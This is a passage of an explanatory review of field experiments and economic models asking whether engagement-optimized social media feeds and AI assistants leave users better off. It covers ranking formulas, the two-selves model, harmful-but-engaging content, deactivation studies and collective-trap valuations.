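# Does optimizing for engagement serve users? Evidence from field experiments on social media and AI assistants

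## What are engagement and welfare, and how can an experiment compare them?

A person opens a social media app at ten in the evening to answer one message, scrolls through the feed for an hour, and afterwards wishes they had gone to bed instead. The company has a detailed record of that hour, including which posts the person opened and how long each one stayed on the screen. If the company judges its product by time spent, it will count the hour as a success even though the person regrets it. When a company tunes a product so that people use it more, does it leave those people better or worse off by their own later judgment?

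Engagement is measured use of a product, such as clicks, replies, time spent, sessions and return visits. Welfare is how well off a person is. Companies often tune social media feeds, and sometimes AI assistants, to increase engagement. Researchers can test the effects with field experiments, which randomly assign users to different conditions while they use a product in daily life.

Companies rely on engagement for a practical reason, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. A company may want advertising revenue, or contented users who stay for years, but it has no good way to connect either goal to the decision to show one user one post. Clicks and replies arrive within seconds, and every post in the feed yields some feedback of this kind, so companies use engagement as a proxy for the larger goals.

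### How a feed ranks posts

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes how platforms usually choose which posts to show. A large platform may have millions to choose from. Automated filters remove posts that break its rules, and a fast, rough selection cuts the rest to about 500 candidates. A slower model then scores each candidate for the user. The posts appear in order of score, with some adjustment so that one author or topic does not fill the screen.

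The score starts from predictions. Models trained on records of past behavior estimate how likely this user is to click on this post, like it, reply to it or share it. They need no theory of what makes a post good, because they work from a pattern: how people with a similar history responded to similar posts. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, which is the number of points it attaches to that action, and adds up the results:

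score = (points for a like × chance of a like) + (points for a reply × chance of a reply) + …

X, formerly Twitter, has published its own version. Its documentation (X, 2026) lists fifteen actions that its model predicts, including liking, replying, expanding a photo and dwelling on a post. Blocking the author, muting the author and reporting the post carry negative weights. X released the weights in August 2026, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reports Business Insider's reading that the weights give about 0.5 points for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link.

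Suppose the model compares a friend's holiday photo with a stranger's political argument. The points in this table are X's, and the chances are invented.

| Action | Points | Photo: chance | Photo: score | Argument: chance | Argument: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.05 | 2% | 0.01 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 4% | 0.20 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.10 |
| Total | | | 0.12 | | 0.31 |

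The argument ranks first, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo. The order can reverse if the user is also predicted to have a small chance of marking the argument "not interested". Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's commentary on the published code, puts the August weight for that response at −43.2. A one in 200 chance of it would lower the argument's score by 0.216 to 0.094, below the photo's. The weights also change often. Mick lists five values for "not interested" since August, most recently −55.72, and the weight for a like is now 0.708. None of the fifteen actions is a judgment the user makes the next morning about whether the post was worth seeing.

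Video platforms also use viewing time to rank videos. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click, which encouraged misleading thumbnails. It then switched to expected watch time. A video with a 20% chance of a click and one minute of viewing per click has an expected watch time of 0.2 minutes. A video with a 5% chance of a click and ten minutes of viewing per click has an expected watch time of 0.5 minutes, so it ranks higher under the newer system despite being less likely to be clicked.

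Thorburn and colleagues point out that no real platform ranks by engagement alone. The formula usually has other terms, such as a penalty for posts that are probably low-quality news. But engagement is the core of the score on all the major feeds for which they found public information.

### How a company can tune an assistant the same way

An AI assistant writes its replies instead of picking them from a stock of posts, so tuning it requires changing the model itself. The company records conversations and what users did after each reply, then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict how users will react. The assistant produces several replies to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and further training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

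Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot partly on the predicted chance that a user would add a heart emoji to its reply. Users do this for roughly one message in a thousand. The training also used scores for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. For hearts, the researchers tried weights of 0.1 and 0.3. They treat hearts as a practical stand-in for satisfaction and do not claim to optimize satisfaction directly.

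Return visits are harder to train on than hearts, because a heart is attached to one reply, while a person may come back the following week for reasons unrelated to any single reply. Han and colleagues mention next-day return as a possible signal but warn that long-term outcomes such as retention can be difficult to model. They count a user as retained if the person is active between 8 and 14 days after first using the chatbot. Developers can instead train on a quick signal and check afterwards whether use has risen. For instance, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* describes a 2023 test of reward models that predicted whether a conversation would continue, with retention tracked over thirty days.

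In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the stated goal of raising engagement. Annotators judged which of two replies was more engaging, and other models predicted whether the user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs up. The team used those predictions to select training examples. They then tested each new version on randomly sampled users for seven days and compared their engagement with that of users on a baseline version.

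Companies call this kind of field experiment an A/B test. It could also show effects on welfare if the company measured welfare as well as use in both groups, though deciding what to measure is difficult.

### Three meanings of welfare

On one view, people are doing well when they feel good. Researchers who take this view ask participants about their mood, anxiety or satisfaction at random moments of the day, or ask them to recall how they felt over the past few weeks.

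Economists more often equate welfare with getting what one chooses. By that standard, the hour of scrolling was worthwhile because the person could have stopped at any minute and did not. This reasoning relies on revealed preference, which means inferring what people want from what they do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Raghavan (2022) notes that platforms typically assume behavior reveals what users want, but objects that people do things online that they later regret.

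The objection appeals to another standard, under which people are well off when they get what they want on reflection. A reflective preference is what a person wants after thinking it over, away from the moment of temptation, or in hindsight. It is easily confused with a stated preference, which is what a person says they want when asked. For example, a user who taps "show me more like this" halfway through a scroll states a preference without much thought. Setting a thirty-minute limit over breakfast is an action rather than a statement, but it probably comes closer to a reflective preference.

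The same result can be a gain by one of these standards and a loss by another. Imagine an experiment that removes all news of a distant war from people's feeds for a month. The participants report better moods. Halfway through, the researchers offer a button that restores the news, and most participants press it. At the end, most say they would rather be sad and informed. Removing the news improved their moods, but it went against what most of them chose and what most of them preferred on reflection. The evening of scrolling may have been pleasant while it lasted, and the person chose it, but on reflection it was a loss. More data would not resolve either case, because the disagreement is about what welfare consists of, so researchers can only state clearly which standard they applied.

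Engagement and welfare can also diverge without weakness of will. Raghavan gives the example of a person looking for a tutorial video. One short, clear video serves that person well but produces little engagement, while a series of confusing ones keeps them watching longer.

### Why correlations cannot settle the matter

A survey can show whether heavy users of an app are less happy than light users, but even a strong link would not show that the app is the cause. Unhappiness may lead people to scroll more, or something else may cause both. Losing a job, for example, can leave a person with more free time and lower spirits. Researchers can adjust for unemployment if they asked about it, but not for causes they did not record. Following the same people over several months removes the effect of fixed differences between them, but a bad day can still lead someone to spend the evening on their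 phone.

A survey can also err in the opposite direction. If sociable people use an app more and are happier for unrelated reasons, the survey may miss harm the app causes.

Designers face the same problem when they study engagement itself. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of the chatbot Zo, raises the question of whether a chatbot should encourage long conversations if people might then return less often. It leaves the question open because correlational data cannot fully answer it.

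### What a randomized experiment adds

Random assignment ensures that people's circumstances don't determine which version of a product they use. Researchers might recruit 2,000 users and have a computer randomly choose who gets a changed feed. The others form the control group, which keeps the ordinary feed and shows what would have happened without the change. With groups this large, traits such as unemployment, sociability and poor sleep are about equally common in both, as are traits that nobody measured. A later difference between the groups is then due to either the change or chance, and statistical methods can estimate how large chance differences tend to be.

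The researchers compare engagement with welfare by measuring both in each group. If the changed feed raises time spent but lowers reported satisfaction, engagement and welfare conflict, at least for that change, those users and that measure of welfare. If both rise, tuning for engagement has served the users in that instance.

One problem that can bias the comparison is attrition, the loss of participants before the study ends. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people to give up an app for a month, and the 200 who miss it most drop out before the final survey. The answers from the remaining 800 will make life without the app look better than it was for the full group. Attrition biases the comparison most when the groups lose different kinds of people, so careful researchers compare who left each group as well as how many.

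Another hazard is demand effects, which arise when participants give the answers they think the researchers want. People paid to quit an app know they have quit and can guess that the study is about whether quitting helps. Researchers can reduce the problem by disguising the study's purpose or by looking at behavior after the payments stop. A subtle change to the order of posts is less prone to demand effects because many participants may never notice it.

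Researchers can introduce errors by choosing which results to report. If the treatment does nothing, a study that tests twenty outcomes at the customary 5% significance threshold will still produce one false positive on average. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers publish their main outcomes and method of analysis before they see the results, so readers can check the finished paper against the plan.

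Studies use different questionnaires, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much an outcome typically varies among people. Suppose participants rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, the control group averages 6, and the standard deviation is 2. An effect of 0.1 SD would raise the treated group's average by 0.2 points, to 6.2. If the ratings follow a bell curve, this would move a person from the middle of the control group to about the 54th percentile. A randomly chosen treated person would have a higher rating than a randomly chosen control about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

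Nobody would notice a difference this small by talking to a few participants, and a small experiment would probably miss it. With 100 people in each group, chance alone typically produces differences of about 0.14 SD. Researchers need nearly 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.1 SD. The average can also hide variation between participants. An average gain of 0.2 points could mean that every participant improved slightly, or that 60% gained a full point and 40% lost one.

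## Why might a system that maximizes engagement leave its users worse off?

For many products, engagement is a reasonable guide to welfare, because people usually go back to things they value. A café with a queue every morning probably makes good coffee, and the owner can learn more from the queue than from a questionnaire. Someone who opens an app each evening has likewise tried it many times and knows what an hour on it is like. They also choose based on facts that no outsider has, such as how tired they are and who else is at home.

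Ranking by past behavior also saves people the trouble of searching. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, cite a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalized rankings produced substantial gains over a single bestseller list, though some people gained much more than others. The experiment used people's choices to estimate consumer surplus, the value they get from something beyond what they pay for it, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that choices reveal welfare.

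Competition should also protect users. If one company's feed wastes their time, a rival can attract them with a better feed, and a company that fears losing them has a reason to improve its own before they leave.

Claiming that users are worse off despite what they chose can also be paternalistic. A researcher who thinks celebrity gossip is worthless may only be expressing their own taste. This objection is weaker when the standard is the user's own later judgment, but someone still has to decide that what a person thinks the next morning should count for more than what they chose the night before.

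### A user with two selves

Raghavan, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan built a model in which even a company that wants only to make its users happy misjudges what makes them happy because it uses engagement as a proxy. Any harm in the model comes from the company misreading its users' behavior.

"The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want" compares a company that maximizes engagement to the host of a party. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it. The guest may have hoped the host would move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

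In the model, a user looks at posts one after another, and two selves share control. The impulsive self reacts only to the post on the screen. The reflective self looks ahead and counts the cost of time. The model measures welfare by the reflective self's preferences, and it does so with four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *q* is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more. The paper's name for this is span.
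- *p* is the chance that a post appeals to the impulsive self. The paper's name for this is moreishness, the quality in a snack that makes people reach for another.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time that one post takes.

If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides, and the user stays only as long as that self expects to gain from staying. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing how the impulsive self will behave.

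A visit therefore has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, each post brings a net gain of *v* − *W*, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average. After that, further posts are worth nothing to the reflective self, but the user remains stuck until a post fails to appeal to the impulsive self. The chance of at least one such extra post is *p*, the chance of at least two is *p*², and so on, which adds up to an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) posts. Each of them costs *W*. Putting the phases together gives:

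average posts viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Utility here means the total gain to the reflective self. If the second formula is negative, the user stays away, and both time and utility are zero. Greater moreishness or span lengthens the visit, but moreishness lowers the visit's utility, while span raises it if posts are worth more than the alternative.

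### The same extra time with opposite results

Suppose a post is worth 3 to an interested user and the alternative is worth 1. The company tries two changes to its feed. One adds cliffhangers and eye-catching thumbnails, which raises moreishness. The other shows more posts on subjects the user came to read about, which raises span. The numbers are invented, and the results are calculated from the formulas.

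| Feed | *p* | *q* | Posts viewed | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| With cliffhangers | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5 + 9 = 14 | 10 − 9 = 1 |
| With more on the user's subjects | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10 + 4 = 14 | 20 − 4 = 16 |

Both changes lengthen the average visit from 9 posts to 14, but the cliffhangers reduce the user's benefit by five-sixths, while the better selection of subjects nearly triples it. A company that ran an A/B test and measured only the length of visits would judge the two changes equally successful.

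If the company keeps adding cliffhangers, visits grow to 15 posts when *p* reaches about 0.91. At that point the user's utility is zero, and any further increase in *p* makes the user quit. Raghavan and his co-authors prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing that varies, the feed with the highest engagement gives the user no net benefit. The company would see use climb steadily and then stop, which resembles a heavy user suddenly deleting an account.

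### Why the sign depends on the content

Moreish content can also be good for the user. A gripping documentary may hold the impulsive self and also be worth more to the reflective self than a dull one. To represent this, suppose the value of a post is 3 + 0.8*p*, where *p* is its moreishness, and keep *q* at 0.8. Raghavan and his co-authors derive the best level of moreishness for this kind of content, which is 0.5 with these numbers. The average visit is then 6 posts and utility is 11, compared with 5 posts and a utility of 10 when moreishness is zero. Up to that point, engagement and welfare rise together. A company that kept raising engagement would stop only when moreishness reached about 0.93, where the average visit is nearly 19 posts and utility is zero.

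In the model, the most engaging feed can be worse for the user than another available feed for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may have a longer span and a lower value per post, as with the confusing tutorial videos described earlier. If the alternative is worth 1 per video, watching two videos worth 6 each gives a net benefit of 10, while watching five videos worth 2 each gives 5.

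By the same reasoning, engagement is safe to maximize when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Suppose *p* never exceeds 0.05, every post is worth between 2.9 and 3.1, and the best feed for the user produces visits of five posts. By the paper's formula, maximizing engagement then lowers the user's utility by at most about 1.2 units out of roughly 10. A language course may come close to meeting these conditions, but a feed that mixes science lessons with celebrity quarrels probably does not.

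The number of options on the screen also matters. Suppose a video site offers a menu of thumbnails, each with a 10% chance of catching the impulsive self. The chance that at least one does is 27% with three thumbnails and 65% with ten. A longer menu gives the reflective self better options but makes it less likely to make the choice. A company that sets the menu's length by engagement will therefore tend to make it too long, although the paper also constructs a case where the company makes it too short.

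The argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that only the reflective self's preferences count, so posts in the stuck phase are worth nothing even if the user enjoys them. This is wrong if welfare means feeling good. The second is that the reflective self correctly predicts its own future. Such a user avoids any product with negative expected utility, so the product can lose most of its potential benefit but cannot, on average, leave the user worse off than having no product. A model of outright harm must include users who misjudge what they are getting, or something else that keeps them on the platform, such as the presence of all their friends.

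### When harmful content is profitable

A company funded by advertising has a more direct reason to favor time on the platform over users' welfare, because more time lets it show more ads. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) reports that advertising supplied about 97% of Meta's revenue in the last quarter of 2024.

In *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024) argue that a company that maximizes engagement benefits from showing users harmful content when that content complements time on the platform. Two goods are complements when having more of one makes the other worth more, as with printers and ink. Harmful content of this kind makes the whole visit worse but makes the next minute more worth staying for. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, the same economists and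 Jesse McCrosky (2025) describe a user who dislikes coming across toxic posts but, having seen one, cannot resist reading the comments and perhaps replying.

In symbols, the user chooses an amount of time *t* to maximize

*u*(*t*, *h*) − *w*(1 + *a*)*t*

where *h* is the share of harmful content, *w* is the value of the user's time and *a* is the advertising load, meaning the amount of advertising that comes with the content. Ads make each unit of content take longer. Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025), in *Essays on Economics of Media*, treats the advertising load as a price that users pay in attention: when it goes up, they spend less time. More harmful content lowers *u* overall, but if it is a complement, it raises the benefit of a little more *t*. The company can then keep users for longer at the same advertising load, or raise the load without losing their time.

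Suppose a woman reads a friendly feed for 30 minutes and gets $3 of benefit, after subtracting the value of her time. Another 15 minutes would not be worthwhile, so she leaves. On a different evening, the feed includes an insult aimed at people like her. Seeing it lowers her benefit by $1.50, but spending 15 minutes answering back is then worth 50 cents to her, so she stays for 45 minutes and ends up with $2 of benefit. If the company earns two cents a minute from ads, its revenue from the visit rises from 60 cents to 90, while her benefit falls by a third.

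Staying was the right decision given what was on her screen, and her loss came from what the company put there, not from a lapse in self-control. So even a person with perfect self-control can spend more time on a product that has become worse for them. People who barely found the platform worthwhile will leave when it gets nastier, so harmful content raises total engagement only if the extra time from users who stay exceeds the time lost from those who leave.

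The woman would pay at most $3 for the friendly evening and $2 for the hostile one, so a company funded by subscriptions has no reason to show her the insult. It gains nothing from her extra 15 minutes and loses up to a dollar in fees. This holds as long as each user's benefit doesn't depend on what other users do. In an online appendix, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues show that the incentive can return if people value a busy platform, since quarrels that keep others posting may make a subscription worth more. They also explain that users may like seeing a platform punish people who break the rules, so a company can profit from showing some harmful posts and removing others. The visible removal of hateful posts is therefore weak evidence that a company gains nothing from them.

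A company may also choose advertising over subscriptions. Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2024) model a platform that can either charge a fee or show ads, where some users misread what ads reveal about a product's quality. Unless these naive users understand ads nearly as well as sophisticated users do, the platform shows ads aimed at the naive users, and the sophisticated users don't use it.

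### Whether competition corrects the problem

Banchio and colleagues test the argument that a harmful product would lose users to rivals. In their model, an established platform has some advantage over a newcomer, and each decides how much harmful but engaging content to show. Rational users, unlike naive ones, take the harm into account when they choose a platform.

If few users are rational, competition does not help. The established platform earns most by showing naive users as much harmful content as it can. The rational users move to the newcomer. The established platform is now too unpleasant for them to return to, so the newcomer can add harmful content too, until these users are barely better off than with no platform. Total welfare is the same as under a monopoly. The naive users can be worse off than if neither platform existed, which cannot happen in the model with two selves.

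If most users are rational, the established platform has to keep its feed fairly clean to hold on to them, and a strong platform treats its users better with a rival than without one. But competition can lower welfare when the share of rational users is middling. A monopolist would moderate its feed somewhat to keep the rational users. Once there is a rival, keeping them requires a much cleaner feed, which reduces engagement from everyone. A strong established platform may then prefer to let most of them go and exploit the users who remain.

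The argument from competition therefore depends on how many people foresee the harm, which the model assumes rather than estimates, and on the size of the established platform's advantage. If that platform has any advantage, the market in the model never reaches the best outcome for users, which is to have no harmful content.

### Temptation and the value of the alternative

So far the user's alternative has been a single number. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, make it central, because whether a video is good for someone depends on what that person would otherwise be doing. Each option in their model has an enrichment value, which is what the user truly wants from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

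choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. In the table it is 0.25, so the user gives temptation three times as much weight as enrichment. The options are adapted from the paper's examples, and the values are invented.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture on language models | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
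| Cat video | 2 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Gambling online | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Studying for an exam | 10 | 2 | 4.0 |

For example, a man might gamble online whenever nothing on a video site appeals to him. If the site recommends only a lecture, he gambles and gains nothing. If it recommends a science show, he watches it and gains 6. If it recommends both the science show and a cat video, he picks the cat video and gains 2. Adding the cat video reduces his gain by 4, whereas in a standard model of choice an extra recommendation does no harm because people can ignore it.

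Now suppose the visitor is a student who ought to be studying. Both the science show and the cat video would leave her worse off by keeping her from her work. The lecture is dull enough that she would go back to studying, so the best recommendation for her is the lecture or nothing.

Ranking by clicks would put the cat video first for both the gambler and the student. This harms the student a great deal but helps the gambler a little, and it serves the gambler better than a recommender that offers only worthy material. One of the paper's authors once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. A system that ranked films by what people say they ought to watch would keep recommending films they put off watching.

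Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform with full knowledge of these values should recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment:

chance the user picks the item × its enrichment + chance the user declines × enrichment of the alternative

In practice the platform would have to estimate the values from clicks, ratings and surveys about what people do elsewhere. This requires assuming that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, the rule produced more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. Those users behaved as the model specifies, so the simulations test the method but not whether real people behave that way. Another test used real film ratings but simulated clicks. The researchers say the model fits YouTube and Netflix better than social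 feeds, where people take in a post almost as soon as it appears.

Uğurel and Yabe apply a similar idea to recommending outings, where a poor suggestion also sends the user across town. Under one of their rules, the system recommends an outing only if the chance that the user will gain from it, after accounting for travel, exceeds a set threshold. Otherwise it recommends nothing and lets people choose for themselves. They too have tested this only in simulation.

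### What an experiment could check

The model with two selves predicts that a pause screen in a feed will give people who are stuck a chance to leave, while people who are still interested will carry on. If researchers add pause screens for randomly chosen users, a large fall in use together with higher satisfaction afterwards would suggest that the feed is very moreish. If use hardly changes, the feed probably is not very moreish. Turning autoplay off should work in the same way, with a larger effect for more moreish kinds of video.

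How often users return could distinguish the two feeds that both produced visits of 14 posts. Suppose the value of the user's alternative varies from evening to evening. With the original feed, the user opens the app whenever the alternative is worth less than about 1.67 per post. The cliffhangers lower that threshold to 1.07, and the better selection of subjects raises it to 2.14. Visits should therefore become rarer with the cliffhangers and more frequent with the better selection. The difference will appear only after users have learned what the new feed is like, so a test lasting a few days could miss it.

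Researchers can also ask people how much they had wanted to see and compare the answer with how much they saw. In the example, the user sees 4 more posts than they wanted with the original feed, 9 more with the cliffhangers and 4 more with the better selection. Minimizing unwanted use for its own sake would be a mistake, because it is zero for a person who never opens the app.

An experimenter can test the model of harmful content by hiding such content from a random half of users. If the model is right, time spent should fall and welfare should rise. The model would be wrong about that content if both fell. In a survey experiment on toxic posts, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues measure engagement by clicks on the comments and welfare by the payment people require to read similar posts in future.

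Researchers could test this explanation against the two-selves explanation by offering users tools and seeing which ones they want. The woman who stayed to answer an insult would want a filter that removes insults. A daily time limit would only stop her from answering, which is the best thing for her to do once she has seen one. Someone who struggles to control their impulses would find the time limit useful even if the feed contained nothing hostile.

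The predictions about competition are harder to test on individuals. Warning a few thousand people about harmful content might change which platform they use, but it would not change what the platforms show, because companies in the model respond to the share of rational users in the whole market. Researchers would need to compare entire countries or regions, ideally with warnings introduced in a random order.

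To test for temptation, researchers should record what people would do without the recommendation. The same tempting video should help people who would otherwise do something worse and harm people who would otherwise do something better, so its average effect could be close to zero even if its effect on each group is large. Researchers could add one such video to the recommendations of randomly chosen students, during exam weeks and during holidays, and ask them the next day how well they had spent the evening. The model predicts a larger loss in exam weeks. It also predicts that some students would have been better off without the extra video, even though they were free to ignore it.

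## What do people gain and lose when they give a product up?

Adding a single video to someone's recommendations tests one small part of a product. To compare the whole product with whatever people would do instead, researchers run deactivation experiments, in which they pay some users to stop using it for a set time. These experiments can measure welfare by how much money people demand before they leave, or by how they feel once they have left. The two measures conflict for social media, since people demand money to leave but feel better after leaving.

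### How a deactivation experiment works

The researchers start with each person's willingness to accept (WTA), the smallest payment for which the person would give up the product for a set time. People who expect to receive whatever sum they name have a reason to name a high one, so economists often use the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism. The participant names a price, and a computer then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the participant receives the offer and gives up the product; otherwise, the participant keeps the product and receives no money.

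Suppose a woman would need $40 to leave Instagram for four weeks. If she names $60 and the computer draws $50, she misses a deal that would have left her $10 better off. If she names $20 and the computer draws $30, she has to leave for $10 less than Instagram is worth to her. Naming $40 avoids both mistakes. Her price affects whether she gets the offer but not how much it is, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

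The researchers then set a payment and admit only people who would accept it, since they cannot get the others to leave the platform. A computer randomly chooses who gets paid to stay off it for the full period. The researchers often pay the control group to leave too, but only briefly. Everyone knows they are in a study about quitting, which reduces demand effects and gives both groups a similar reason to stay in the study until the final survey. The researchers check compliance with the platform's records or with software on participants' devices, and compare the groups at the end.

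### Facebook and Instagram

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who left spent more time watching television alone and socializing with family and friends. They knew less about the news and became less politically polarized. Their subjective well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. This is roughly 25 to 40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help therapy, according to Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*.

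*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, much larger experiment, conducted before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers ran it jointly with Meta, which owns both platforms but could not block publication. They recruited people who used one of the platforms for at least 15 minutes a day and would leave it for $25 a week. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay away for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay away for the first week only, so the comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks away.

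Some of the people paid to stay off Facebook logged back in. On a typical day during those five weeks, 15 to 20% of the paid group used it, compared with about 90% of the control group. Excluding the people who returned would have undone the random assignment, because they may differ from those who stayed away. The researchers therefore kept everyone and scaled up the difference between the groups. The offer removed about 87% of normal Facebook use, so a difference of roughly 0.052 SD between the groups implies an effect of 0.060 SD for staying away completely.

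| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users invited | 10.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Participants in the main sample | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Completed the final survey | 17,802 | 13,480 |
| Felt happy more often (SD) | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Felt depressed less often (SD) | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Felt anxious less often (SD) | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Overall emotional state (SD) | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Fall in time on the platform, per day | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |
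| Fall in time on all apps, per day | 9 minutes | no clear change |

The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is less certain, because it misses the preregistered threshold after the researchers correct for the 61 outcomes they had planned to test, many of them political.

Both effects are small. Leaving Facebook would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. A review of 419 trials found that psychological interventions improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average. The effect of leaving Facebook was about 22% of that average, and the effect of leaving Instagram was about 15%. Seven earlier experiments on giving up social media had found a larger average effect, 0.11 SD, but with far fewer people. Their estimates ranged from 0.02 SD in a sample of 151 to 0.47 SD in a sample of 140.

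According to the phone records in the last two rows of the table, about three-quarters of the time people saved on Facebook went to other apps, as did all of the time they saved on Instagram. The Instagram experiment therefore compared Instagram with other apps such as TikTok, YouTube and web browsers. If those have similar faults, a small gain from leaving one app is a poor guide to what people would gain by leaving them all. The participants in 2018 reported a bigger shift to offline activities, but they were relying on memory.

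A deactivation effect also combines everything a platform does to a person, good and bad, and some of those individual effects may be surprising. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding only toxic posts made users' mental health worse.

Leaving Instagram helped women aged 18 to 24 most, by 0.111 standard deviations, while the estimates for other groups were less than half as large. Leaving Facebook helped people over 35 more than younger people. The researchers had not preregistered these comparisons, so another experiment should confirm them before anyone relies on them. The researchers found no clear evidence that the effects depended on political engagement, but the experiment took place during an election campaign, which is an unusual time to measure anxiety. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the experiment,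 and it included nobody who wanted more than $25 a week to stop using the platform.

### When people would rather everyone left

In these experiments, each person leaves while most of their friends stay. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students what they would want if the others left too. The students valued four weeks of TikTok or Instagram in three situations:

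1. The student leaves and everyone else stays.
2. The other participating students at the university have been asked to leave for pay, and the student decides whether to leave as well.
3. All participating students, including this one, leave together.

The researchers told the students that they would carry out the collective deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the university. In the third situation, they recorded whether students wanted to be paid for the deactivation or would pay to make it happen.

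| Average valuation among active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted to leave after others have been asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Payment *offered* for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

TikTok is worth $55 to the average user by the usual measure, but 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay to have everyone, including themselves, leave the platform.

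To see how both can be true, count a campus without TikTok as zero. Students would pay $24 to move to that campus from the present one, so being on TikTok with everyone else is worth −$24. They want $55 to leave alone, so being off TikTok while everyone else is on it is worth $55 less, or −$79. If the others have left, students still want $39 to follow them, so being on TikTok without them is worth $39. This table follows from the averages if the collective deactivation is complete:

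| | Other students stay | Other students leave |
|---|---|---|
| This student stays | −$24 | $39 |
| This student leaves | −$79 | $0 |

The student is better off staying on TikTok whatever the others do. But if everyone stays for this reason, each ends up at −$24, when they would be at zero if everyone left. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Bursztyn and colleagues call it a product market trap, and it can arise even when people have self-control and accurate beliefs. The usual measure of consumer surplus doesn't capture this trap because it compares using TikTok with being the only person who has left, so part of the $55 is what people would pay to avoid being left out.

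The best outcome in the table is keeping TikTok while classmates give it up. The researchers connect this to evidence that people enjoy having what others lack. There may also be a simpler explanation, since a student whose classmates have left can still watch videos from everyone else.

A general dislike of technology companies, or of seeing others on their phones, is unlikely to explain the students' answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps, the students placed a large positive value on keeping those for everyone. This does not rule out a dislike of TikTok in particular. Doubt that the collective deactivation would happen could also have affected the answers. On average, students gave it about a 45% chance for Instagram, and those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform's existence.

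A bigger limitation is that only 57% of the people who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The averages above also leave out students who don't use the platform. When *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) includes them, the average payment offered to remove TikTok from campus rises from $24 to $43. Users who wished the platforms did not exist most often said they stayed for fear of missing out.

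### What people say AI assistants are worth

The best-known valuation of AI assistants comes from a survey that did not require anyone to give them up. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would go without all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for one month for a sum of money. Each person saw one amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500.

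One answer shows only whether a person's WTA lies above or below one figure. By combining the answers, the researchers can estimate what share of users would accept any given sum *p*. They fit a curve of this form:

share accepting = 1/(1 + e^−(α + β ln *p*))

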